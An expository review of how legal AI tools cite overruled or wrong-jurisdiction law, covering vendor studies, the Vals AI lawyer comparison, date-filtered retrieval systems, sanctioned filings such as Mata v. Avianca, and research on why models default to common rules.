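While preparing that study, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for the constitutional test for abortion laws, and it gave the "undue burden" test from the overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Since 2022, courts have normally asked only whether a law has a rational basis, which is much easier for a state to show. This error would be hard to catch even with a perfect record of which cases are still good law. The researchers left the answer out of their results because they obtained it before registering their questions.

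Lexis cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* rather than *Casey*. *Reynolds* was a real decision that described the *Casey* test, and no court had overruled it. LexisNexis's citator, which tracks later rulings, marked *Reynolds* with a positive symbol. The symbol was accurate for *Reynolds* itself but did not cover every older rule the opinion described. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a valid case containing the test the tool had stated.

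A filter that removed overruled cases would have removed *Casey* and kept *Reynolds*. To catch the error, a program would have to detect that the passage from *Reynolds* depends on *Casey*, and then check whether *Casey* had been overruled.

Practical Law made the same mistake. It answered that the undue burden test applies to state restrictions on abortion before a fetus is viable, and cited three articles that all discuss the overruling. One even has "Overturning of Roe" in its title. Better retrieval would not have fixed this answer, because the search had already found the information needed to get it right.

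Lexis twice presented old law as valid while citing the decision that had ended it. One answer described a California precedent on searching cars for identity documents and cited the case that had overruled it. Another described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the judgment that had struck the law down. Courts usually set out the old rule before explaining what is wrong with it, so a passage from the first part of an opinion can look like a statement of current law.

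Westlaw's tool had a different problem. It sometimes repeated a rule from a case that was no longer good law on some point, without citing the case. Westlaw's citator marks such cases with a red flag. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any with a red flag. This safeguard would keep flagged cases out of the citations but leave their rules in the text, with no link for the reader to check.

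### The 2025 comparison with lawyers

A later study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), also tested human lawyers. Law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, and in July 2025 the testers put them to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

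The four products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. These percentages are average marks out of three, not the share of correct answers. Overall scores, which also included marks for sources and presentation, were 74% to 78% for the products and 69% for the lawyers.

Fourteen questions involved the law of more than one place, and participants scored 14 points lower on those on average. Only ChatGPT did equally well on these and the other questions, and the lawyers also did worse on them. Vals AI nevertheless lists complex questions across jurisdictions among the tasks on which lawyers still had an advantage.

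The drop is weak evidence of conflation. There were only 14 questions, so a single zero in place of a typical score lowers a participant's average by more than five points. Counsel Stack timed out on the one question that covered all fifty states, and ChatGPT and the lawyers lost marks on it mainly for citing poor sources.

The fifty-state question, about how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance, also went out of date during the study. The answer key from March 2025 listed Colorado, Maryland and New York, but Colorado's rule expired on 1 July, just before the testers collected the answers. ChatGPT named only Maryland and New York, whose rules were still in force. Vals AI accepted this as correct, although marking strictly by the key would have penalised it.

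The instructions made it easier to find the right law than it would be in practice. Each question came with a direction such as "Search California primary law to answer this question", because some products let users filter by place. The participants therefore rarely had to work out whose law applied. One question named the wrong place by accident, and the lawyers and three of the four products identified the error and answered under the right law. Vals AI excluded that question from the results, but the answers suggest that these three products did not follow the instruction automatically.

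Naming the state in a question did not prevent other mistakes about which law applied. One question asked what California law offers a buyer when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers understood that the question was about selling securities and got full marks. Some of the products searched real estate law, which uses the same terms. The four products scored between 3% and 80%.

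The marking scheme is also lenient about sources. An answer could earn two of the three points for sources even if it cited a court whose decisions were not binding or a law the legislature had since replaced. Losing the third point lowered the overall score by about 13 points out of 100. Magesh and colleagues would have counted some of those answers as hallucinations, so the 80% in 2025 doesn't show how much the tools improved after 2024.

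Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, appears in the published results. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. Vendors that expect to do badly have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's tools perform. Vals AI does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026.

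### Filtering by date and place

A more direct remedy is to store every version of a statute with its dates and remove those that don't apply before the model sees them. Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that the UK, Australia and Canada already publish statutes as they stood on past dates. They also show how a collection without dates can become outdated: a quarter of the statute sections cited in an earlier Thai benchmark have changed at some point.

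The French system that Cymbler and colleagues built separates finding an article from choosing its version. Its index contains the first, middle and last version of each article, which is enough to identify the subject. The system picks the five articles that best match the question, and a program then looks up the version of each that was valid on the date in the question. The model receives only those versions, so it never has to choose between near-identical texts. This is useful for French tax law, where the article on tax-exempt income alone has had 94 versions.

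The models answered nearly every question correctly with this system, but the questions were well suited to it. Each specified a single date, and 84% also gave the article's number. Cymbler and colleagues did not test questions that compare two versions or ask for the text "before" a reform. They also did not test whether the system might return a version not yet in force, although their collection includes provisions that take effect as late as 2031. Prior and colleagues likewise tested their German date filter on questions that stated a date.

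De Martim distinguishes the day on which an official database records a change from the period in which the change has legal effect. The two can differ when a legislature delays when a law takes effect, makes it retroactive or corrects a printing error. A database that stores only one date per provision will get these cases wrong, even though it handles ordinary amendments correctly.

Filtering legal sources by place requires more than matching a name. For the Seattle tenant, the filter should keep federal statutes, which also apply in Washington, and Seattle's own limit on deposits, but remove California's section and the rules of other cities. For court decisions, it has to account for which courts bind which others. Even then, a model can misuse the sources it receives. In the CrossLex experiment, searching only the provisions of the right legal system raised the scores only a little.

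### When a court changes the meaning but not the text

Putting dates on statutes doesn't capture every change in the law, because a court can give old words a new meaning. De Martim gives the example of the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution. The wording of that clause has not changed since 1988, but Brazil's Supreme Court has repeatedly changed its position on whether people can be imprisoned after an appeals court upholds their conviction, while further appeals are pending.

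| Year of ruling | Prison before the last appeal? |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Yes |
| 2009 | No |
| 2016 | Yes |
| 2019 | No |
| 2024 | Yes after a jury verdict, otherwise no |

A date filter would return the same constitutional wording for each of these years. A model that had learned about the 2019 ruling could therefore conclude that imprisoning someone in 2017 was unlawful, while citing the text that was in force that year.

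De Martim proposes recording each such ruling as an event with its date, its court and its effect on the provision. A search would then call a function such as

statesAt(*r*, *T*, *c*),

where *r* is the provision, *T* the date and *c* the legal context, meaning the relevant place, institution or kind of proceeding. The function returns the wording or interpretation that was valid under those conditions, and the system can list the rulings and amendments behind it. The 2024 ruling shows why it needs *c*. On the same day and under the same provision, a defendant whom a jury convicted can go to prison immediately, while one whom a judge convicted may have to wait.

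In American law, such a record would link the *Casey* test to the decision that ended it. A system could then warn the user whenever a passage relied on that test, even if the passage came from a valid case such as *Reynolds*. But someone would first have to find and label all those passages.

Building the record is the hard part, because a court sometimes abandons a rule without announcing it, and lawyers may disagree for years about whether it has. De Martim recommends that a system refer such cases to a person instead of guessing. Automating the rest would also introduce errors, since even the best models often failed to identify which cases the Supreme Court had overruled. De Martim's paper proposes a design and reports no experiment measuring how much it would help.

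### Training a search agent to use dates

A model that runs its own searches has to include a date in them. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, found that search agents rarely do this, and trained one to do it more often. Their agent, LegalSearch-R1, uses a small model with 7 billion parameters. It can search both the web and a collection of 16 major Chinese statutes in which every version has a start and end date.

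When the agent searches the statutes, another model first extracts any dates from the query. A program removes the versions that were not in force at that time, and three search methods then rank what is left. The program combines their rankings with the formula

score = Σ *w* / (60 + *rank*),

where the weight *w* is 3 for exact keywords, 2 for similarity of meaning and 1 for a standard measure of shared words. A provision that all three methods rank first scores 6/61, or 0.098, and one that they all rank second scores 6/62, or 0.097. If an old and a new version took those two places, almost nothing would separate them. Removing one of them beforehand is much safer than hoping that it will rank lower.

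Fan and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning. It attempted each of 3,584 training questions several times, and training made it more likely to repeat the methods used in its more successful attempts. It earned a reward only for a right answer in the required format, never for mentioning a date. Even so, the number of its queries that mentioned a date rose from about 100 to more than 250 during training, presumably because those searches led to right answers more often. On each of two sets of test questions, the finished agent wrote more than 500 queries with dates, compared with 97 to 227 for other search agents. These are counts rather than shares of all queries, so part of the difference may come from the agent searching more.

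In one test case, the agent had to decide an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 in which a recorded will contradicted a notarised one. The agent learned from a web search that the Civil Code of 2021 had changed the priority of notarised wills. It then searched the statutes for the period of the dispute and found the old Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one. The other agents applied the Code and reached the opposite result.

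LegalSearch-R1, a search agent, averaged 55.9 across seven tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without search, averaged 50.6. Most of the difference comes from one task, reciting an article of a law as it stood in a given year. The agent scored 96.7 on that task and DeepSeek scored 63.3, which is unsurprising because the agent could look up the text. On the other six tasks, the agent averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek 48.4. The agent is therefore very good at finding the right version of a law, but there is little sign that this improved its answers to other legal questions.

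Without the statute search, the agent earned an average reward of 0.47 by the end of training, against 0.56 for the full agent. Recitation questions made up a seventh of the training set, enough to explain the whole gap. Fan and colleagues also tested only Chinese law and left court decisions out of their collection, so the agent has no record of changes like those in Brazil.

### The date and place a filter needs

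All these filters require a date and a place, and which ones to use can be the point in dispute. Fan and colleagues treat the date as part of the question and typically use the year of the events. This worked in the inheritance case because every relevant date fell long before the Code. If a contract dispute ran from 2019 to 2022, the old and new law would each have been in force for part of that time, so the filter would keep both and the model would again have to choose between them.

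Filtering by the year of the events can also be wrong. China's criminal law, like that of many countries, applies a later rule to an earlier offence if the later rule is milder and the case is still open. In such a case, a filter set to the date of the offence would hide the rule that applies. The transitional rules of China's Civil Code create similar exceptions in private law. To set the filter correctly, a program would first have to apply these rules, and so answer part of the legal question before it searches.

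The same is true of place. The engineering firm in Kansas had a contract under Texas law. A search filtered to Texas would find the right contract law but the wrong time limit, and one filtered to Kansas would do the opposite. Setting a separate filter for each issue would solve this, but only for someone who already knew that a Kansas court treats time limits as procedural. The Vals AI study avoided the problem by telling participants where to search, which a real client is unlikely to do.

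A system can still avoid hiding the choice from the user. Under de Martim's rules, it should report that it has no version of a law for a given date rather than substitute the current one. If several rules could apply in different legal contexts, it should return them separately. For the engineering firm, it would give both time limits and the courts that apply each.

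## What sanctioned court filings show and what they hide

Tests show which errors models make, but not which ones people rely on. Court records show some of the errors people relied on, because a judge who catches a faulty AI-assisted filing often describes it in a public order.

### Two time limits in *Mata v. Avianca*

In August 2019, a metal serving cart hit Roberto Mata's knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. He sued the airline, Avianca, in a New York state court in July 2020, but it had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, which automatically halted lawsuits against it. The parties dropped that case, and Mata sued again on 2 February 2022. Avianca moved the new case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years to sue, so Mata was about five months late. New York law allows three years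 for injuries caused by negligence.

The brief that Mata's lawyers filed in reply is famous for its invented cases, but it also relies on New York's longer time limit. In *Affirmation in Opposition*, Peter LoDuca (2023) argued that state courts can hear claims under the treaty, that Mata had met New York's deadline by suing in one, and that Avianca could not change the deadline by moving the case. But a court's power to hear a treaty claim doesn't let it replace the treaty's time limit with its own. The argument conflated the two sets of rules by applying a real New York deadline to a claim that the treaty governed. LoDuca's fallback argument was that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the treaty's two-year limit, and for that he cited the nonexistent *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

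In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) mentions the New York limit only when quoting Avianca's reply that Mata had cited no existing authority for using it. He ordered LoDuca, the firm and Steven Schwartz, the colleague who had written the brief, to pay $5,000 between them for submitting invented decisions and then standing by them. In a separate ruling the same day, he rejected the New York limit and dismissed Mata's claim as too late, but he imposed no penalty for arguing the wrong limit. Under Rule 11, which governs what a lawyer certifies by signing a federal court filing, an incorrect legal argument is punishable only if it had no chance of success.

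It is unclear whether ChatGPT or Schwartz chose the New York limit. Castel found that ChatGPT was the only source of Schwartz's substantive arguments, but the prompts he quotes all concern the bankruptcy point. Schwartz had practised only in state courts, so he could easily have chosen the state limit himself.

ChatGPT did make a related mistake in the chat history that Schwartz gave the court, telling him that the answer depended on the law of the country where the lawsuit was filed. Castel corrected this in a footnote, noting that courts have generally read the treaty as setting a uniform period for all its member countries. ChatGPT's answer had some basis, because the treaty leaves the method of calculating the period to the law of the court that hears the case. Judges rarely see this kind of error because they normally receive only the filing, not the conversation behind it.

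The brief also cites real decisions, but Castel found that all but two of them did nothing to support its arguments. One of the invented opinions mixes up Washington, D.C., and Washington State. It is labeled as coming from a federal court in D.C. but discusses the state's courts.

### American spelling and a British housing duty

In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a taxpayer appealed to a British tribunal against a penalty for failing to notify the tax authority of a liability. She submitted nine decisions that turned out to be invented. According to Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal*, the tribunal noticed that six of the decisions used the American spelling "favor" and that all but one of the nine concerned penalties for late filing rather than failure to notify.

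The spelling suggests that the model learned from a lot of American text, but there is no sign that it used American tax law. Its confusion of the two penalties comes closer to mixing up legal rules. A taxpayer can avoid either penalty by showing a reasonable excuse, which may be why the model treated them alike. The tribunal dismissed the appeal, and Law Gazette reports that the judge would have reached the same decision without the fake cases.

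A filing in *Ayinde v Haringey* misstated a real law. Frederick Ayinde challenged a London council for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide housing during such a review. Sharp and Johnson (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, point out that under the subsection a council "may" provide it. Section 188(1) does impose a duty, but earlier, while the council is still looking into the application. The error may have come from applying that duty to the wrong stage, or simply from misreading "may".

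The next paragraph of the barrister's document cites a case that doesn't exist, under a reference number that belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. The same paragraph contains "emphasized" with a *z*, the normal American spelling. Some British publishers also use the *z*, so it is a weaker clue than "favor".

### Real cases, wrongly used

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, tracks court decisions about AI errors. Some of the filings he lists cite real authorities that courts had overturned or that the filer misdescribed.

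In January 2026, a lawyer in Delaware filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, after revising it with an AI search tool. Markus Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the opponents told the court the brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The opponents objected again, and the judge ordered him to pay $2,500, although his clients won the fee dispute.

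Opposing lawyers asked an appeals court in California to strike a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the court ordered the lawyer who signed it to pay $7,500 and held him responsible for the errors whether or not he had used AI.

Charlotin lists two appeals from January 2026 that involved overturned law. In *Tolbert v. State* (Georgia), a lawyer relied on an overturned case, misrepresented another authority and included three false quotations, but invented no case. The court referred the lawyer to the State Bar and ordered further training. In *Riverchase v. Goldwyn* (Kansas), a person without a lawyer cited an overturned case, misrepresented two others and invented three more, and received a warning. Charlotin's table has no column for how an error was discovered, so it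 doesn't show who caught these errors.

None of the four filings is known to have applied the law of the wrong state or country. Each contained a false quotation or an invented case, which an opponent could find without deciding whether the cited law applied.

### What the database counts

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 decisions in Charlotin's database on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. *Commit or Abstain?* gives a slightly later total of 2,203, more than half of them from 2026. In the American entries, people without lawyers outnumber lawyers by 885 to 587. Many entries record only a warning, and 116 of the 587 that involve lawyers are marked as including a professional sanction.

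Charlotin labels each entry with the kinds of error involved, and one decision can have several labels. The table counts the labels on the fifty decisions he listed for 9 to 23 January 2026.

| Error | Decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Invented case | 47 |
| False quotation | 10 |
| Misrepresented law | 16 |
| Overturned case | 2 |
| Misrepresented or overturned law, but no invented case | 1 |
| Misrepresented or overturned law, but no invented case or quotation | 0 |

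About a third of the decisions involve misrepresented or overturned law. All of these also involve invented cases, except *Tolbert*, which involves false quotations instead.

Two weeks of decisions may not be typical of the whole database. However, Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 American entries up to October 2025, close to the 94% in the table.

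The labels make conflation hard to count. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, says they cover invented cases, false quotations, misrepresented cases and outdated ones. A brief that used California's deposit deadline in a Washington court has no label of its own, so it would have to count as misrepresented law, along with every other misreading of a real source.

### Why the record probably undercounts conflation

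An invented case is easy to detect. Anyone who looks up the citation for *Varghese* finds a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. It is harder to see that New York's three-year limit is the wrong rule, because the reader has to know that the treaty exists, covers Mata's flight and sets its own limit.

Software has a similar problem. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted errors into half of 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs written before 2022. They added 300 AI-written summaries of what a court had decided, then asked five models to find the errors in a test portion of this collection. With search tools, four of the five found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and of the citations that used another case's name. Weaker models found only about half of the misquotations and misdescribed decisions. GPT-5 found 83% of the misdescribed decisions,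 but about 59% of everything it flagged was a false alarm.

Even this test misses much conflation. None of its five error types covers citing a real, correctly described case that a later court has overruled or that doesn't bind the court in question. The free database the models searched doesn't show whether a case is still good law. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents. The rate of false citations was about 25% for early models, 1.2% for a 2024 model and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. They counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or had the wrong name, and they call the result a lower bound.

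The legal threshold for sanctions also keeps conflation out of the record. A judge who thinks a lawyer has relied on the wrong state's rule can simply reject the argument, as Castel did with Mata's claim. A misapplied case also looks like an ordinary mistake, so it is less likely than a nonexistent one to make a judge suspect AI. Charlotin's database includes only decisions that discuss AI, so it will usually miss filings whose only error is misapplied law.

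The effect on the totals could be large. Suppose half of all filings with invented cases end up in the record, but only one in twenty filings with real, inapplicable law. A record with 100 invented-case filings and 10 inapplicable-law filings would then come from 200 of each. Nobody has measured either rate. But in the test of models on Colombian law, real norms that didn't support the claim outnumbered invented ones by 28 to 1. That ratio covers more than conflation and comes from raw answers rather than court filings, but it shows that invented citations can be the most common kind of error in the court record even if they are a small share of the citation errors models make.

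Most of these mix-ups also never reach a judge. If a Seattle tenant gives up her claim because a chatbot quoted another state's rule, there is no filing to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

### What opponents and judges already catch

Courts can catch inapplicable law, because each side has a reason to attack the other's authorities and judges have to decide which law governs before they can rule. Avianca's lawyers challenged the New York limit in the same five-page reply where they said they couldn't find the cases. Judges find such errors too. In a Canadian case described in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Fake Legal Authorities* (2025), a lawyer's written argument cited a real decision that had reached the opposite conclusion from the one she gave.

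This is a good reason to expect less harm from conflation in court than in a conversation with a chatbot, but the sanctions record is still a poor measure of how common conflation is. An opponent who shows that a case doesn't apply has won the point and needn't ask whether a machine wrote the argument, so the error enters the record as an ordinary losing argument. Opponents without lawyers also can't catch many of these errors. Liu and colleagues note that people who represent themselves often lack access to commercial legal databases, which show whether later courts have overruled a case.

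Lawyers made these mistakes long before chatbots. Castel mentions a 1993 case in which a lawyer failed to disclose that a higher court had set aside the only decision he cited for an argument. The judge admonished him but imposed no sanction. The software that Liu and colleagues tested also found more than ten human citation errors in the briefs from before 2022, though these were typing mistakes rather than misapplied law.

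A misapplied case in a recent brief is therefore weak evidence that AI was involved. The sanctions record also can't show whether AI has made such errors more common, because it has no comparable count from earlier years. Finding out would take random samples of filings from before and after 2022, with lawyers checking whether each cited authority applied.

### What lawyers now have to check

Courts and professional bodies have responded mainly by making the person who signs a filing responsible for checking it. The table gives the central requirement of several American rules.

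| Rule | What the signer must ensure |
|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Legal arguments rest on existing law or a non-frivolous case for changing it |
| New York courts, Part 161 (June 2026) | No fabricated cases, statutes or citations, and no other false information |
| Florida (May 2026) | Legal authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately |
| Texas (proposed) | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |

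New York's rule lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it, but the New York State Unified Court System (2026) requires them to review the filing carefully. According to LexBlog (2026), they must also verify independently that it contains nothing false. A repealed rule presented as current law would arguably count as false information. Florida's wording is narrower, and a check limited to whether a case exists and is cited accurately would not catch an overruled case.

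The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are guidance rather than court rules. The association's House of Delegates approved them on 31 October. Guideline 3A covers diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work, and Guideline 8A covers candour, accuracy and court submissions. The glossary has a single entry for "Hallucination / Fabrication".

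Older duties come closer to requiring lawyers to check a rule's scope. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* notes that the state's existing rules require competence and forbid lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court. A lawyer who unwittingly relies on another state's rule hasn't knowingly made a false statement, but may have worked incompetently. In England, Sharp and Johnson hold that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, before they advise a client or address a court. The Fifth Circuit (2026) says that lawyers must make sure both the authorities and the legal propositions that AI generates are trustworthy.

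Catching conflation depends on checking the proposition a source is cited for. A lawyer could confirm that section 214(5) of New York's civil practice law exists, quote it word for word and correctly report its three-year time limit, and still file the argument that failed in *Mata*.

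## What the errors show about how models keep track of scope

A court filing can show that someone relied on the wrong rule, but not why a model gave it. The model may never have learned the right rule, or it may have learned it and failed to use it. A reminder may be enough in the second case, but in the first the model needs the text of the law.

### Three steps from a question to its rule

Scope-tracking means noticing which conditions an answer depends on, finding the value of each, and keeping those values fixed throughout the answer.

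When the Seattle tenant asks about her deposit, the model has to treat the deadline as varying by state. It then has to establish that she lives in Washington, either from what she wrote or by asking her, and apply Washington's law to both the number of days and the day the count starts. A model that gives her 30 days but counts them from the day she left has identified the right state but still applied part of California's rule.

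*SituatedQA* (2021), an early dataset of questions whose answers depend on time or place, describes each context by a type (time or place) and a value (a particular date or location). In one of its tasks, the model receives both along with the question, so it doesn't have to notice that the context matters or work out what it is. Real users rarely state the context so explicitly, and a legal question can depend on the place, the date and the kind of proceeding together.

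### Four explanations for the same wrong answer

If a model tells the Seattle tenant "21 days", at least four things could have gone wrong.

| Explanation | What the model has learned | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Not Washington's rule | It fails even when the question names Washington, and only the text of the law helps |
| Missing conditions | Both deadlines, but not which state each belongs to | It recognises "30 days" as a deposit deadline but can't say whose |
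| Frequent default | Both rules and their states | Its errors run towards the more common rule, and a cue such as "in Washington" corrects many of them |
| Lost link | Both rules and their states | It answers questions about one state well but makes more errors as states are added or the answer gets longer |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model, since it may know Washington's deposit rule well and Wyoming's not at all.

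The content of a wrong answer offers some evidence. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates stale recall from confabulation, two errors that researchers usually group together as fabrication. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, a Llama 2 model named Tuchel, a former coach, which is stale recall. Naming someone who never held the job would be confabulation. Stale recall shows that the model learned a real fact, but not whether it also learned when that fact was true. Similarly, a model that wrongly gives a tenant California's deadline did not simply invent it, unless it guessed, but all four explanations remain open.

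### Uneven knowledge of three cities

The clearest evidence of missing rules comes from Curran and colleagues. They turned 100 Reddit posts about legal problems into short scenarios and gave each one to three models from late 2024, as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Lawyers then compared each summary with the provision.

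Across the 900 answers, the share containing an error was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These figures include small slips, such as citing the neighbouring subsection. The shares containing a major error were 24%, 37% and 46%, respectively.

The results for Sydney also differed between two statutes. Answers that cited the Fair Work Act, a federal law covering all of Australia, were wrong 39% of the time. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and made an error every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that training data contains more text about the laws of larger places, though they did not set out to establish a cause.

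The two statutes also cover different subjects, and housing questions had the highest error rate in every city. The error rate for housing was 12 percentage points higher than for employment in Los Angeles, where state law governs most of both subjects, and 13 points higher in London, where national law does. In Sydney the gap was 37 points, so the subject alone seems to explain roughly a third of it. The rest is consistent with models having learned state law less well than federal law, although each rate comes from only 75 answers.

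These results do not show how often the models mixed up legal rules, because the lawyers recorded only whether a summary was wrong, not where the wrong rule came from. A wrong notice period for New South Wales could be Victoria's, an old one from New South Wales, or a number that was never law anywhere. The prompt also named the city, so the test did not check whether the models would account for location or ask where the user lived.

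Another result suggests that the errors came from gaps in knowledge rather than swapped rules. Curran and colleagues sampled each answer ten times and found that the more often a model repeated an answer, the less likely it was to be wrong, with a rank correlation of −0.89. A model that firmly associated California's rule with Sydney would repeat it and be wrong every time. Such errors can't have been the main pattern, although only identically worded answers counted as repeats, so the result also reflects how much the phrasing varied.

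### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A wrong answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the rule is missing from the model's parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before a name or number, and having it fill in what was missing. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking ordinary questions, with different wordings and in both directions. For example, they could ask where Oasis played their first gig or which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

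GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Models like these failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, but at most 20% of those it had not stored.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. A model might therefore have stored a little-discussed state rule and still fail to recall it when a tenant asks about it.

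But sections of a state tenancy act may appear in far less text than facts on Wikipedia, so models may have stored fewer of those sections. Calderon and colleagues also excluded facts that change over time. Their experiment shows that recall can fail without any confusion about scope, so a model's failure to give Washington's rule is not by itself evidence that California's rule interfered.

### When a common rule crowds out a rare one

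For one rule to displace another, the model has to neglect the words that tell them apart. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines this mathematically. If a prompt contains conditions *A* and *B*, then *A* overshadows *B* when

*p*(*y* | *A*, *B*) ≈ *p*(*y* | *A*),

where *y* is the model's answer. In other words, the answer is about as likely as it would be if *B* were absent. If *A* is "deposit deadline" and *B* is "Seattle", a model that overlooks *B* gives whatever deadline it most associates with deposits. It can do this even if every sentence in its training data was true.

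Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tested this by training models on artificial data. Pairs of statements shared most of their words and differed in a few, and one kind of statement appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The team measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer where it belonged. This error rate followed the formula

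*R* = α × log(*P* / *P*₀),

where *P* is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and *P*₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate.

The error rate rose in the same way with the ratio of the prompt's length to the number of words that distinguish it. "How long does my landlord in Seattle have to return my deposit?" has a ratio of 12, because only one of its twelve words, "Seattle", identifies the state. The error rate also rose with model size, but this result is the least likely to carry over to current products, because the models had at most 13 billion parameters and were trained on random strings of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues examined OLMo, a model with public training data, they again found that frequent facts tended to displace rare ones.

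On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. Binh Duong province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the questions raised this to as much as 100%, depending on the model.

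An address with abolished names may lead a model to use the old map. Even so, a date alone was often enough to get the models to name the new province, so they had learned it. The default explanation predicts this result, which a missing rule can't explain.

The position of the date mattered too. In a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, where many chatbots receive it. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. They had the date in their input but didn't apply it to the question. When the models could reason and the question itself began with an "as of" date, seven of eight never gave only the old province.

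In Vietnam the models favoured the old map, but on Chinese civil cases they favoured the new law. A general preference for recent or for old information can't explain both. A preference for whatever the training data mentions most could, if the data contains more about the Civil Code than about the statutes it replaced, and more about Vietnam's 63 old provinces than its 34 new ones. The data very likely does contain more about the old provinces, since they had existed for years before the reform. It is less certain that it contains more about the Civil Code, because the old Contract Law had also been in force for two decades and neither team counted the mentions.

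Defaults about place show a similar pattern. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares questions in English that name a culture with questions in the local language that don't. Models did better when the question named the culture, and putting even a random word from that culture in front of the local-language questions greatly reduced the difference. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of questions about cities without cultural context. It seems to have detected that the answer depended on missing information, while the models that answered with a default gave no sign of this.

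Models sometimes default to American answers even when the question names the country. In that setting, American answers made up a larger share of the errors in more accurate models (a correlation of 0.64 among those above 70% accuracy), and Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the American default is more than a fallback for missing knowledge. The correlation shows that American answers decline more slowly than other errors as accuracy rises. Their number can still fall, because a larger share of fewer errors can be a smaller total. For example, a model with 70% accuracy that gives the American answer in 10% of its errors does so in 3 answers out of 100, while a model with 90% accuracy that does so in 20% of its errors gives 2.

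A model can also answer from its training when the text it is given contradicts that training. Phan and Nguyen describe earlier research in which models followed a coherent text that contradicted their training, but often answered in line with their training when other texts supported it. When Phan and Nguyen gave models old and new passages together, small models without knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time. Five models with that knowledge did so at most 5% of the time. Knowledge of a change may therefore help a model use documents about it, but the five models also differed from the others in size or developer.

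### How a year selects an answer inside a model

Experiments on the internal workings of small models show that a condition stated in the prompt, such as a year, can determine which stored fact the model recalls. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020.

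A language model processes text in layers, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year at different positions and layers, and observed when the correct answer became less likely. They found that information about the year reached the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, the model adds the year to its representation of the player's name, giving something like "Ronaldo in 2010". From the middle layers onward, information about the year also passes directly to the last word of the prompt. The model used both routes for most prompts.

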